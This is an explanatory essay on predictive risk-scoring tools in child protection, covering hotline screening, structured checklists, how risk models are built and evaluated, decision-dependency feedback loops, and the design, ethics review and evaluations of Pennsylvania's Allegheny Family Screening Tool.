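# Predictive risk tools in child protection: how they change practice, policy and professional behaviour, and the ethical questions this raises

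## How child protection decisions are made and how a risk score can change them

A predictive risk model in child protection is a statistical model that uses past government records to estimate how likely a child is to come to harm, or to enter foster care, within a set period. Agency staff receive the estimate as a risk score, often from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest), and consider it when deciding what to do about a family. Agencies or researchers in the United States, New Zealand, Denmark, England and Japan have built such models. The best known is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which supports hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Supporters point out that a busy worker cannot read everything the government holds on a family. Critics answer that those records reflect poverty and past official attention at least as closely as they reflect danger to children. Much of the disagreement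 is about how a score changes decisions that people were already making.

### From the hotline call to removal

Suppose a teacher in the United States calls her state's child abuse hotline about a six-year-old boy who has missed two weeks of school and has told her that he, his mother and his baby sister are sleeping in a car. The family is imaginary, but the steps that follow are the usual ones described in *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a factsheet from the federal Children's Bureau. States differ in the details.

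The teacher's call is a referral, a report to the agency that a child may be abused or neglected. State law requires teachers and many other professionals to report their suspicions, and professionals made more than 70 percent of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. The call screener, the worker who takes the referral, decides or advises whether to screen it in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one). She has the teacher's account and whatever the agency's files hold about the family, but she has not seen the boy. She has to judge whether the account contains enough information to follow up and whether it meets the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. A family sleeping in a car is a borderline case under that definition. American agencies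 received about 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the federal statistics.

If the screener sends the call on, a caseworker responds within a few hours to a few days. She may speak with the mother, the boy, his teacher and his doctor. If she believes the children are in immediate danger, she may move them to a shelter, a relative or a foster home during the investigation. When the investigation ends, she makes a finding. "Substantiated" typically means she believes abuse or neglect took place, and "unsubstantiated" that the evidence was too weak or the facts did not meet the legal definition. In low-risk cases, some places let her skip the finding and work out what help the family needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Child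 Welfare* (2026) reports that the allegations agencies screened in fiscal 2024 involved 7.7 million children, 3.0 million of whom had cases that led to an investigation or another response. Agencies found 532,228 children to be victims that year.

The caseworker's next step depends heavily on how much future risk she sees. She may close the case, refer the mother to a housing charity, or offer services at home. The mother can refuse these services, but the agency can then ask a juvenile court to order them. Removal, which means taking a child from home and placing the child in foster or other care, requires a judge's approval, either in advance or after the agency has acted in an emergency. About 175,000 children entered foster care in fiscal 2025. Neglect was a factor in 55 percent of those entries and inadequate housing in 10 percent.

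Much of the evidence a judge hears comes from the agency. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes a Midwestern agency where caseworkers use their notes and risk assessment scores to justify their recommendations to the court. An early impression formed under pressure can therefore influence what the court hears. *Clinical Judgement and Decision-Making in Children's Social Work* (Kirkman and Melrose, 2014) found that time and workload pressure made staff in English children's services rely more on intuition when handling first reports.

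### Checklists and structured decision making

Agencies were trying to make these judgments more consistent long before anyone proposed a predictive model. In the 1980s American agencies began to adopt risk assessment forms. The most elaborate system to develop from these is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms that covers a case from the first call to the child's return home. Evident Change's *SDM Policy & Procedures Manual for Child Protective Services* (2025), written for the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, shows how such forms work. At intake the worker ticks the allegations that apply. If any are ticked, the recommendation is to screen the report in, and if none are, it is to screen the report out. This is a default rule, meaning that a given result leads to a given action unless someone with authority decides otherwise. The worker can override the recommendation but must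 record a reason.

The caseworker completes a later form within 30 days of the start of an investigation, and this form adds up points. In the imaginary family's case, the complaint concerns neglect (1 point), the youngest child is under two (1) and the family is homeless (2). If nothing else applies, the neglect score is 4, the risk level is moderate, and the form recommends closing the case, as long as a separate safety assessment has found no threat. If an agency also investigated the mother for neglect years ago and found nothing, the form adds a point for any earlier investigation and another for an earlier neglect investigation, "substantiated or not". The score rises to 6, the risk level rises to high, and the form recommends opening the case for ongoing services whatever the present investigation finds. The caseworker can raise the risk level but not lower it. She may still act against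 the recommendation if she explains why, and a supervisor reviews the form. The manual defines the risk being measured as the risk of "future system involvement", which is not quite the same as the risk that a child will be hurt.

A form of this kind captures only part of what the worker knows. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a checklist that more than 30 American states have adopted. They compared the checklist with caseworkers' free-text notes, which earlier researchers had coded as numbers, in 2,000 Washington cases. The checklist entry was "no risk" in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27.2 percent where they described economic hardship, and 22.6 percent where they described a lack of basic resources. The checklist also recorded moderate or higher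 risk in 45.4 percent of cases where the notes gave no sign that the child was unable to protect himself or herself.

Saxena and colleagues warn against reading these figures as error rates, because the same caseworker wrote both records and they can differ for good reason. She may mark sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, and write in her notes that the other parent now keeps the child safe. The caution is fair, but a model that uses the form without the notes has no record of the protective parent. Saxena and colleagues also found that "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors of a caseworker's overall risk rating, with each step up the scale raising the odds of a higher rating by about half. That item records how a parent reacted to the worker, so a frightened or angry parent scores badly on it whatever the child's situation.

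### How developers build a predictive risk model

Unlike SDM, a predictive risk model doesn't need anyone to fill in a form. *Making the Most of Predictive Analytics* (2018), a policy brief for agency leaders from Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall, explains that developers take data agencies already collect, find patterns that preceded a particular outcome in past cases, and rate new cases by how closely they resemble the earlier ones.

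To build a hotline model, developers typically gather several years of old referrals and assemble, for each child, what the agency could have known on the day of the call. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) uses a set of more than 30,000 Allegheny County calls with over 1,000 items per call, including the allegations and the criminal justice, child welfare and behavioural health histories of everyone connected with the call. Next, the developers choose an outcome, such as removal within two years, and mark which children had it. They then fit the model on one part of the data. In logistic regression, a common technique, this means finding a weight for each item so that the weighted sum gives the best estimate of the odds of the outcome. They test the result on referrals they held back. If they put siblings from a single call on both sides of that split, the test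 overstates the model's accuracy, as happened with the first Allegheny tool. Finally, they turn the probabilities into a simple scale for staff.

Predictive models are usually judged by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the outcome above a randomly chosen child who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Using family network data in child protection services* (James, McLeod and colleagues, 2019) lists 0.77 for an Allegheny model with 112 predictors and 0.76 for a New Zealand model with 132. Models with these scores are useful for ranking children but poor at forecasting what will happen to any single child. Life outcomes may be inherently hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) reports "extraordinarily low"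 predictability across hundreds of them, but draws no conclusions about particular policy uses.

Which outcome a tool predicts matters more than which technique it uses. Nobody has a reliable record of harm. Many cases go unreported, small children cannot describe what happened to them, and official findings depend on local law and practice. In 2024, Maine's official victim rate was 15.4 per 1,000 children and New Jersey's was 1.2. Child Welfare Monitor finds it implausible that this gap reflects a difference in actual abuse. A death is unambiguous, but Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall note that deaths are too rare within one system to model. Developers therefore use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for harm. Removal of the child from home is attractive as a proxy because it is serious, the agency's own files record its date, and a court has normally reviewed it.

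The outcome a risk model predicts can also be something the agency does. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe their audit of a national model in an unnamed Latin American country, which scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. The developers tried five proxies and chose entry into a programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict that one best. Many children whose rights are badly violated never enter such a programme, because there are no places, a judge decides otherwise, or no one refers them. The model therefore directs staff toward children who resemble the agency's past caseload.

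The same audit shows that a model with a high AUC can still flag mostly children who will never be separated from their families. The model had an AUC of 0.94, but only about 3 children in 1,000 were ever separated. Alerts were triggered for the top 5 percent of scores, which included 73 percent of the children who were separated. Among 1,000 typical children, the system would therefore flag 50, of whom about 2 would be separated and about 48 would not, and it would miss roughly 1 child who would be separated. The commissioning institutions received the audit in March 2020 and never published it.

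### What changes once staff see a score

A risk score first changes which cases get a social worker's attention. James and colleagues describe a hopeful case in which a social worker is about to close a report, but a high score alerts her to a relative with a documented history of abuse and she looks again. A low score can draw attention away from a child, which is harder to notice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a caseworker will set a child aside because the model is "94 percent accurate". They also found that the model rated children who were citizens as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrant children lack the identity number that links records. The ethical question of accuracy therefore includes which groups a model is accurate for. It is also partly a question of fairness, because families who rely on public services leave more records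 than families who pay for private ones.

Workers who pay attention to a score can come to defer to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a randomised study outside child protection in which expert data analysts went along with an AI agent's arbitrary preferences in 86 percent of choices. Those analysts were choosing statistical methods, and a hotline worker deciding about a child's safety may behave differently. There is some evidence that workers' own judgment is worth keeping. In the field experiment in *Better Together* (2025), children did at least as well when workers decided with a score as they would have done under a favourable version of a rule that used the score alone. Deference also raises the question of who is responsible. If a screener follows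 a score she cannot check and it turns out to be wrong, the family needs to know which person made the decision.

Fear of blame also pushes screeners towards investigating. Munro studied British inquiries into deaths from child abuse and found that 75 percent of them concluded that professional errors had contributed significantly. A screener knows that if she screens out a child with a score of 20 and the child dies, the score will be in the file, whereas hardly anyone will ask why she sent a caseworker to a family who turned out to be fine. This probably leads to some defensive decisions, which protect the worker more than the child and subject the family to an investigation. Whether that is fair to families is a question about the agency's culture as much as its software, though a score makes it easier to document what the worker can be blamed for.

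Caseworkers also work around risk scores. In the field studies that Moon and colleagues summarise, they used their discretion to soften racially biased results, tried to guess which facts drove a score, and sometimes gamed the model to get a better result for a family. Park, writing as head of the organisation behind SDM, concedes in *Why Structure Decisions in Child Welfare* that a determined user can manipulate even the best tool where oversight is weak, but maintains that nothing else has outperformed SDM. It is hard to say in general whether working around a score is good, because it may correct an injustice or make a family's outcome depend on which worker took the call. Having to guess what drives a score is more clearly bad, because a parent's right to contest a decision is of little use if even the worker has to guess at the reasons.

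Over time, risk tools may also weaken workers' skills. In ethnographic research in Queensland, Australia, Gillingham found that child protection workers did not use four SDM tools as the designers intended, and that the tools tended to undermine the development of their expertise. *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* includes in its title the complaint "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". Nesta, a British innovation charity, calls the supposed conflict between evidence and professional judgment "misplaced and outdated" and argues for structured professional judgment, which combines them. That may work in an agency that trains its staff well, but many agencies do not keep staff long enough to develop that judgment. American caseworkers average under two years in the job, according to a figure Saxena and colleagues cite.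 This matters because an agency that relies on human judgment as a safeguard needs workers who can assess a case without the score.

Agencies also change their rules to incorporate risk scores. A manager may decide that any referral above a certain score goes to investigation by default, so a screener who once had to justify investigating a family now has to justify not doing so. Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall recommend that staff be able to override a model's recommendation "with appropriate justification and supervisor approval". This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes every override more work. Setting the threshold is a policy decision because it determines how many families are investigated, yet those families have no obvious place to contest it.

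Agencies also find new uses for risk scores. The same brief describes with approval how they have moved from asking "Who is at greatest risk?" to asking "Who first?" and "Who more?", so that a score might set priorities for services or adjust contractors' performance ratings. Each step can be reasonable, yet together they can lead far from what anyone approved. This is called function creep, the use of a tool or its data for purposes beyond the original one. Consent matters most here, because a mother who once gave her details to a drug treatment programme did not agree to their use in scoring her as a parent. The brief urges agencies to specify who may receive risk rankings and when, and to keep model output from driving legal decisions such as ending a parent's rights.

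### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A risk score is meant to affect the outcomes it predicts, which makes it unusually hard to build and check. The recorded outcomes depend on what the agency decided at the time, a problem called decision dependency.

In a hypothetical group of 100 children with identical histories, 40 will come to harm if the agency does nothing. Screeners send 80 of the children for investigation, and the help that follows cuts the rate of harm in that group from 40 percent to 10 percent. The records then show 8 harmed children among the 80 investigated and 8 among the 20 whose cases screeners closed, so a model built on all the records puts the risk for such children at 16 percent. A screener deciding whether to close the next such case needs to know the risk if she closes it, which is 40 percent.

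*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two estimates of risk. A standard model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome Y for cases with the same known information X, given how screeners handled such cases in the past. The useful quantity is E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if those cases were not investigated. A standard model underestimates this risk for families who respond well to help, so its scores may lead screeners not to investigate them.

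The same problem makes it hard to check the model's accuracy. Suppose the model correctly gives such children a 40 percent risk of harm without help, and the agency keeps acting as before. At the end of the year, 16 of the 100 children have come to harm, so the model seems to have greatly overestimated the risk. In fact, 24 children escaped harm because someone helped them, but they appear in the data as false alarms, indistinguishable from children who were never in danger.

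A model that predicts removal can look more accurate because its scores prompt investigations. An agency rarely removes a child whose family nobody has visited. A high score leads to a visit, the visit makes removal possible, and a removal then counts as a correct prediction. This is the opposite of what can happen to a model that predicts harm, which looks less accurate when its scores prompt help that prevents the harm.

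A partial remedy is to train the model only on cases that screeners closed. In the invented example, those 20 children give the right answer, 8 in 20 or 40 percent. This works if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the closed ones are like the investigated ones, and if every sort of case has some chance of being closed. Coston and colleagues concede that nobody can test the first condition from the data. It fails whenever screeners react to something outside the records, such as a child crying in the background of the call. The remedy is also easy to overlook. Zhang and Coston asked 11 AI language models to write the code for such a predictor. With no hint about the problem, none of the first six models tested handled it in the child welfare task, and five newer ones handled it in 23 percent of attempts. In 57 percent of attempts, the newer models' explanations mentioned the problem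 but their code didn't solve it.

Another option is to check scores against events the agency does not itself produce, such as hospital visits. Moon and colleagues point out that this does not fully solve the problem, because agencies step in once they rate a family as high risk, which may prevent the hospital visit.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Decision dependency becomes a feedback loop when a model influences decisions and developers later use the records those decisions produce to judge or retrain it. The figures in the following example are invented and deliberately simple.

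Two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 1,000 children each, and in each group 50 children come to harm in a given year. Investigators who visit a harmed child detect the harm 80 percent of the time. In the first year the agency investigates 200 children in A and 400 in B, perhaps because B's families deal more often with people who must report suspected harm. Within each group, it picks children regardless of whether they have been harmed. It therefore records about twice as much harm in B, concludes that B is twice as dangerous, and carries out all 600 of the second year's investigations there.

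| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmed each year | 50 | 50 |
| Year 1: investigated | 200 | 400 |
| Year 1: harmed children among them | 10 | 20 |
| Year 1: harm recorded | 8 | 16 |
| Year 2: investigated | 0 | 600 |
| Year 2: harmed children among them | 0 | 30 |
| Year 2: harm recorded | 0 | 24 |

Children in both groups faced the same risk of harm throughout. After two years the files contain 8 cases from A and 40 from B, so a model that includes group membership, or anything correlated with it such as district or benefit history, will rate B's children as far riskier. The change did not help the agency find more cases, as it recorded 24 in each year, and 50 harmed children in group A went unnoticed. If A and B are racial groups, the result is a racial disparity in investigation rates that the agency's own statistics appear to justify.

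An analyst could have caught the mistake after the first year by dividing recorded harm by investigations, since 8 in 200 and 16 in 400 are both 4 percent. After the second year this is no longer possible, because there are no new investigations in A. In practice, screeners do pick out worrying calls, and a score that beats chance would find more harm in both groups, which weakens the loop without removing it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found something close to this loop in the model they audited, where children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That may be because danger runs in families or because the agency returns to families it already knows, and the records are not enough to tell which.

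James and colleagues tried to limit this feedback loop in New Zealand, where Māori children account for 30 percent of births but 57 percent of the children in the child protection system by the age of five. They analysed 1,113,858 reports about 271,593 children. Their model left out the number of earlier reports that social workers had sent on for investigation, so that one decision to investigate would not become a reason for the next. It still included the number of earlier reports, interventions and findings of maltreatment, both for the child and for relatives. Because a finding can only follow an investigation, past decisions to investigate could still affect the score. The outcome they predicted, which they call "estimated concern", also depends on past decisions, because a child counts as high concern if, within two years, the agency makes a finding, holds a family conference, reaches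 a family agreement or sends a later report for investigation. The model's error rates were very similar across ethnic groups, but James and colleagues measured those errors against records of these same decisions.

Their model reached an AUC of 0.675 with 12 predictors, and they offered it as a demonstration, not a tool for use. For any such tool, they recommend that an agency use the score only for the first decision on whether to investigate, never to justify a later care decision, and that it not show the score to the caseworker who visits the family.

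## Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: how a risk score became part of agency policy

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, adopted both of those limits when it launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. Only hotline staff see the score, and they use it only to decide whether to investigate. The county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare and as still in use. The county has since changed the model and the rules for using it several times, and published its reasons for most of the changes.

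### From the 2014 tender to the launch

Pennsylvania sorts reports into two legal classes. A child protective services (CPS) report alleges abuse or severe neglect, and the county must investigate every one. A general protective services (GPS) report alleges less immediate concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county may close it without an investigation. About four reports in five are GPS reports, and the county uses the score only for those.

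Before 2016, screeners handled GPS reports without any structured risk assessment, whether a checklist like SDM or a predictive model. They had unusually rich records, because the county had already linked its files on child welfare, jail bookings, mental health care and drug treatment. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) explains that screeners had no consistent way of weighing these records. For example, a father's recent trouble with the law might decide one case and be overlooked in another.

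The county said it introduced the risk score because screening missed the worst cases. Dalton (2017), a department official, reports in the slides *Using Predictive Modeling to Improve Child Welfare Decision Making in Allegheny County* that four in five children who died or nearly died from abuse had been the subject of a report that staff did not send for investigation. For April 2010 to February 2015, the developers found 21 children with a report more than 50 days before such an incident, and screeners had closed 10 of those reports. The two figures may cover different years and groups, but only the developers' count is limited to cases in which an investigation might have come in time.

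In 2014 the department invited proposals for better ways to use its linked data. It received 15 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. In mid-2015 the team and the county chose the hotline over scoring every child at birth, judging it the most promising, ethical and practical place to use a score. The first version cost $1,185,424, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). About a third of that paid for two outside evaluations, a large share for a government software project.

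The department held six meetings about the project. At three early meetings, it gathered the views of funders and selected outside groups. The other three were open to the community, and the department invited more than 30 organisations, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. Vaithianathan told The Chronicle of Social Change, a child welfare news site, that the response was neither positive nor negative. She thought people did not see the project as a big change, because screeners could already look at the same data.

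The clearest design decision that the county connects with these discussions was to leave race out of the model. After talking to community groups, its own staff and its ethics reviewers, the county decided that the model could use race only if race made it substantially more accurate. Race did not, since the model put 49 percent of the children involved in fatal or near-fatal incidents into its top group with or without it. In the developers' tests, the proportion of Black children in the top group was 3.76 times the proportion in the lowest group when the model used race, and 2.66 times when it did not. Other items, such as jail records, still carry some of the same information as race. Apart from this decision, the meetings look like consultation on a project that was already under way and that nobody who attended had the power to refuse.

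### How the rules turned a score into policy

The first version of the tool ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and used two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the agency investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if the agency closed the case. The developers tested more than 800 variables on 76,964 records of children in past referrals and kept 112. They ranked the results and divided them into twenty equal bands, so a child with a score of 20 is in the top 5 percent of estimated risk.

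The screener saw a single number, the highest score that any child on the call had received from either model. If an older child scored 12 and 15 and a younger one 7 and 11, the screen showed 15. Using the highest score enlarges the high-risk group and makes a high number more likely for families with more children. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children by design, but under the second version 24 percent of referrals met the county's high-risk rule, presumably because one high-scoring child brings in the whole call.

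A score alone is only advice, and a screener can give it as much weight as she likes. The county limited that freedom in several ways, including by requiring staff to generate a score before finalising any GPS decision. How well this rule worked depended on working conditions. In late 2017, because of staff shortages and a rise in calls, screeners sorted reports into three piles by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. The department admits it was lucky to notice, and it now monitors how long each step takes.

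A stronger rule was the "mandatory screen-in". If a child's foster care score passed a threshold near the top of the scale, the software marked the referral for investigation, and only a supervisor could override this, with a documented reason. The county chose the threshold to catch as many fatal and near-fatal cases as possible. In practice, supervisors and screeners sent only 61 percent of these referrals for investigation, but the rule made closing such a case an exception that managers would review.

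The second version, which the county rolled out in December 2018, took this further. When a referral meets the high-risk rule, the screener no longer sees a number. She sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" and a decision already set to investigate. She cannot tell whether the family scored 18 or 20, which makes it harder to treat the result as one piece of evidence among several. The county also added a rule that closes some low-scoring referrals by default, so staff must override the software to investigate them. This may spare some families the burden of an investigation, but it also requires a screener with a vague worry about a child to make a case for acting on it.

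| | First version (2016–2018) | Second version (from late 2018) | Rules published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | Foster care, and a new report | Foster care | Foster care |
| Default is to investigate | Foster care score near the top of the scale | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 |
| Default is to close | No such rule | Score of 1–10 and all children 12 or older | Score of 1–12 and all children 7 or older |
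| The screener sees | A number and a category, with an alert for top scores | A label if a default applies, otherwise a number | A label if a default applies, otherwise a number |
| Who can depart from the default | Supervisor, with a documented reason | Supervisor, with written justification for closing a high-risk case | Supervisor |

The last column comes from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The low-risk rule has expanded the most. It first covered families whose children were all at least 12, and now covers families with children as young as seven. Both changes to the rule only required altering two numbers in a settings table, yet they determine which families the county will normally leave alone.

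The model changed as well. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the re-referral model gave high scores to children caught up in custody disputes, where one complaint can lead to repeated calls. Screeners did not think these cases called for an investigator. Black children were also most over-represented at the stage of reports from the community. The second version therefore predicts only placement in foster care. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero, and it kept 126 of 451 variables.

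Some data had also drifted. The systems that recorded mental health diagnoses had changed their categories, so the live figures no longer matched the data the developers had used to build the model. The county had no automatic check to catch this. The county removed most of the mental health and drug treatment data, along with public benefits records, and added birth records. At the screeners' request, it also added the current allegation. The developers had deliberately left this out so that the score would measure long-term risk and the screener would judge the complaint. The county agreed to the change because it raised staff confidence in the score. However, a screener who weighs a serious allegation alongside the score may now count it twice.

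The second version was more accurate than the first, with an AUC of 0.76. The first version's AUC at launch was about 0.70, after the developers corrected the error with siblings that had inflated the earlier figure to 0.77. The department's 2024 paper labels scores from July 2019 onwards as Version 3, the latest version it names. The department's web page gives no version number.

The department has never shown the score to investigators, to caseworkers who handle the case later, or to the courts. In 2019 it was considering whether to relax this restriction by giving scores to the manager who assigns investigations or to investigators' supervisors. It even considered replacing the state's required risk assessment with the score. Each use would have been a step towards function creep. In 2024 the department reported that no investigator or caseworker ever sees the score.

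### The ethical case for the more accurate tool

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethics review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, who studies social work at the University of California, Berkeley. The county calls the review independent, but the developers' 2017 report lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract. They were therefore judging a project in which they were partners, though that does not make their reasoning wrong. The county published the review in a package dated March 2017, seven months after screeners began using the tool.

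Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, note that someone already decides every day which reports to investigate, and that any way of deciding will sometimes send investigators to families who pose no danger and sometimes leave a child at risk. They argue that a tool should be judged by whether it makes more mistakes than the method it replaces, and they believe that predictive models make fewer than either checklists or experienced professionals. They see "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", because a county that rejects it accepts extra mistakes and owes a justification to the people who suffer from them.

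Dare and Gambrill answer several other objections with the same kind of comparison. Being labelled high-risk can stigmatise a family, but screeners were already drawing conclusions from poverty. Families did not agree to this use of their records, but a hotline call gives the county a reason to look, which it would not have if it scored every newborn. Screeners were also already entitled to see the records, though Dare and Gambrill add that this point holds only to the extent that the tool delivers what a diligent screener could have found. That is a serious qualification, because a diligent screener could have found the jail booking but could not have worked out 112 weights and compared the family with every other family in the files.

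They accept that biased records can lead a model to overstate the danger in Black families. In policing, they say, similar bias can produce a feedback loop of stops and arrests. They think child protection differs because a high score leads to a visit from a professional who can find out whether the child is really at risk and offer help.

Their approval comes with conditions. Training must stress that a score can mark a safe family as dangerous or miss a child at risk, and must teach staff to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits a first impression. Only trained people who need the score for their work should see it. The response to a high score should be supportive and as unintrusive as possible. The county must monitor the tool continuously and must not treat it as a chance to cut staff or budgets. Finally, the services that follow must be effective. They compare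 this to asthma, where diagnosing more cases does little good without effective treatment.

The county agreed with the review and met several of the conditions. It gave staff three hours of training based on real cases, hired two outside evaluators and restricted access to the score. Its response was weaker on three points.

The county said that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because it already held the data and screeners could already see it. This leaves out the reviewers' qualification about the diligent screener. The county also stated as official policy that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that, for the highest scores, a worker's judgment prevails only if a supervisor documents the reason.

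The third point concerns field screens, short home visits that staff make before deciding whether to open a full investigation. The county had required one for any GPS report involving a child under seven. The developers found that screeners became more inclined to close cases involving Black children when they had to make these visits, and Dare and Gambrill cited this as evidence that the visits reduced racial disparities. When the county launched the tool, it limited the age-based requirement to children under four. It added other triggers, such as four reports in two years without an investigation, and staff could still choose to make a visit. But staff rarely used most of the new triggers, so the launch weakened a safeguard that the reviewers had singled out for praise.

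### Does accuracy justify a tool that does not lead to help?

The comparative argument has two parts that need testing, and the first is the premise that the tool is more accurate. It ranks families better than simple rules do. The developers compared it with a rule that flags any call involving someone with two or more referrals in the past year. That rule flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children in them entered foster care within two years. Among children in the same number of referrals with the highest scores, 27 percent did. But this comparison measures how well the tool predicts foster care placement, which is partly the agency's own decision.

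To check whether the score also tracks harm, Vaithianathan and colleagues matched it to records from the hospital that most children in the county use. With the second version of the tool, children in the high-risk group had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury, compared with other referred children. The link was weaker for Black children (1.23) than for other children (1.60). As a control, the team looked at cancer, which the score should not predict. They found no clear link overall and concluded that the tool picked out only abuse-related injuries. Among non-Black children, however, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than for abusive injury. Cancer is rare, so this may be chance, but the result weakens the claim that the hospital data confirm what the score measures.

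The second part of the argument is that greater accuracy benefits children, which is true only if the visits and the help that follows reduce harm. Suppose a county can investigate 100 families a month. Its old method picks out 20 families in which a child would otherwise come to serious harm, and a new tool picks out 40. If the visits and help halve the risk, the old method prevents harm in 10 families and the tool in 20. If they have no effect, neither method prevents any harm, and 100 families have still been investigated.

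A more accurate tool can also spare families. If it finds as many endangered children with half as many visits, the families no longer visited are better off even if the county's services are poor. This benefit depends on the county actually making fewer visits. The developers accept that investigations can harm families, and argue that society should want to keep investigations to a minimum, other things being equal.

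Dare and Gambrill see the problem, which is why they make effective services a condition. The county narrowed that condition in its reply. It agreed that prediction should lead to better services, but wrote that its immediate concern was to identify the right children to investigate, so that "the 'intervention' resulting from the prediction is the investigation". By that definition, a visit from an investigator is enough to meet the condition.

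Later county documents suggest that help was indeed the weak point. In 2019 the department reported that its process still left "far too many" high-risk cases without services or without the right priority. It also explained that staff often declined to investigate the highest-scoring cases because many involved teenagers whose troubles did not look like abuse or neglect to the screeners. Hospital data showed that these teenagers did face a raised risk of injury, including self-harm, so their scores may well have been right, but the action attached to a high score was an investigation of their parents. The department concluded that it should find the teenagers support outside the child protection system and called this an ongoing challenge.

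The comparative argument gives the county a good reason to prefer a better ranking over a worse one if it will investigate the same number of families anyway, but it does not show that families benefit from being investigated. Dare and Gambrill's conditions imply this limit, and a county that quotes their conclusion without meeting those conditions does not really have their approval.

### What the evaluators found

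Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, examined how the county introduced the tool and published its report in January 2018. It interviewed 23 administrators and staff before the launch, spoke to staff and outside organisations four months after it, and surveyed screeners in September 2016 and February 2017. By the second survey, every respondent felt adequately prepared and 94 percent understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident that it could assess risk. Seventy-two percent used it at least occasionally when making recommendations, and 11 percent always did. The proportion who expected it to make practice worse rose from 6 to 11 percent. All the percentages in the second survey fit a group of 18 people, so that rise probably means one screener and then two.

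Over 60 percent of respondents rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Most of them reasonably explained that the score already drew on those records or that they had searched them earlier. Still, high scores seldom led screeners to take a second look at the file, and supporters expect that second look to be one of the main benefits.

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University studied the tool's effects on children in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). They compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of the tool's use, when the county produced a score only if a child on the call already had a county record. That rule excluded many newborns whose parents had long histories with the agency.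 One of their methods was an interrupted time series, which fits the monthly trend before a change and tests whether the trend's level or slope shifts afterwards.

They found that the tool changed which children staff investigated but did not increase the proportion investigated. Investigated children became more likely to need further action, meaning that the agency opened a case or received another report within two months. In the department's simpler figures, the share of GPS investigations after which the agency opened a case rose from 34.3 percent in a comparison year before the tool to 39.1 percent under the first version. This is fairly good evidence that screeners were choosing better, because the investigators who opened the cases had not seen the scores. The gap between Black and white children in case openings also narrowed.

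Two hoped-for gains did not appear. Children whose cases screeners closed were no less likely than before to be reported again, and individual screeners were no more consistent, although only 11 had handled enough cases in both periods to test this. New reports after a closed case became slightly more common among children aged four to six, the age group that had lost its mandatory home visits.

That result shows the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the launch came with the new field screen rules, and screeners, who had mainly gathered information, also began making recommendations to their supervisors. The default for high scores began at the same time. Because all these things changed together, a time series can show that something changed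 in late 2016 but not which of them was responsible. The earlier years were not stable either. A state law that took effect at the end of 2014 had widened the duty to report, so the number of calls was rising and the share that staff investigated was falling.

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared 31,379 children in GPS cases from the same period before the tool with 20,114 children from October 2019 onwards, when the later model was in use. The tool's effect was harder to isolate this time because more than three years separated the two groups and the COVID-19 pandemic fell in the middle of the second period. To allow for outside changes, the evaluation also examined CPS reports, which the county investigates whatever the score. If an outcome changed as much for CPS cases as for GPS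 cases, the score is unlikely to be the main cause.

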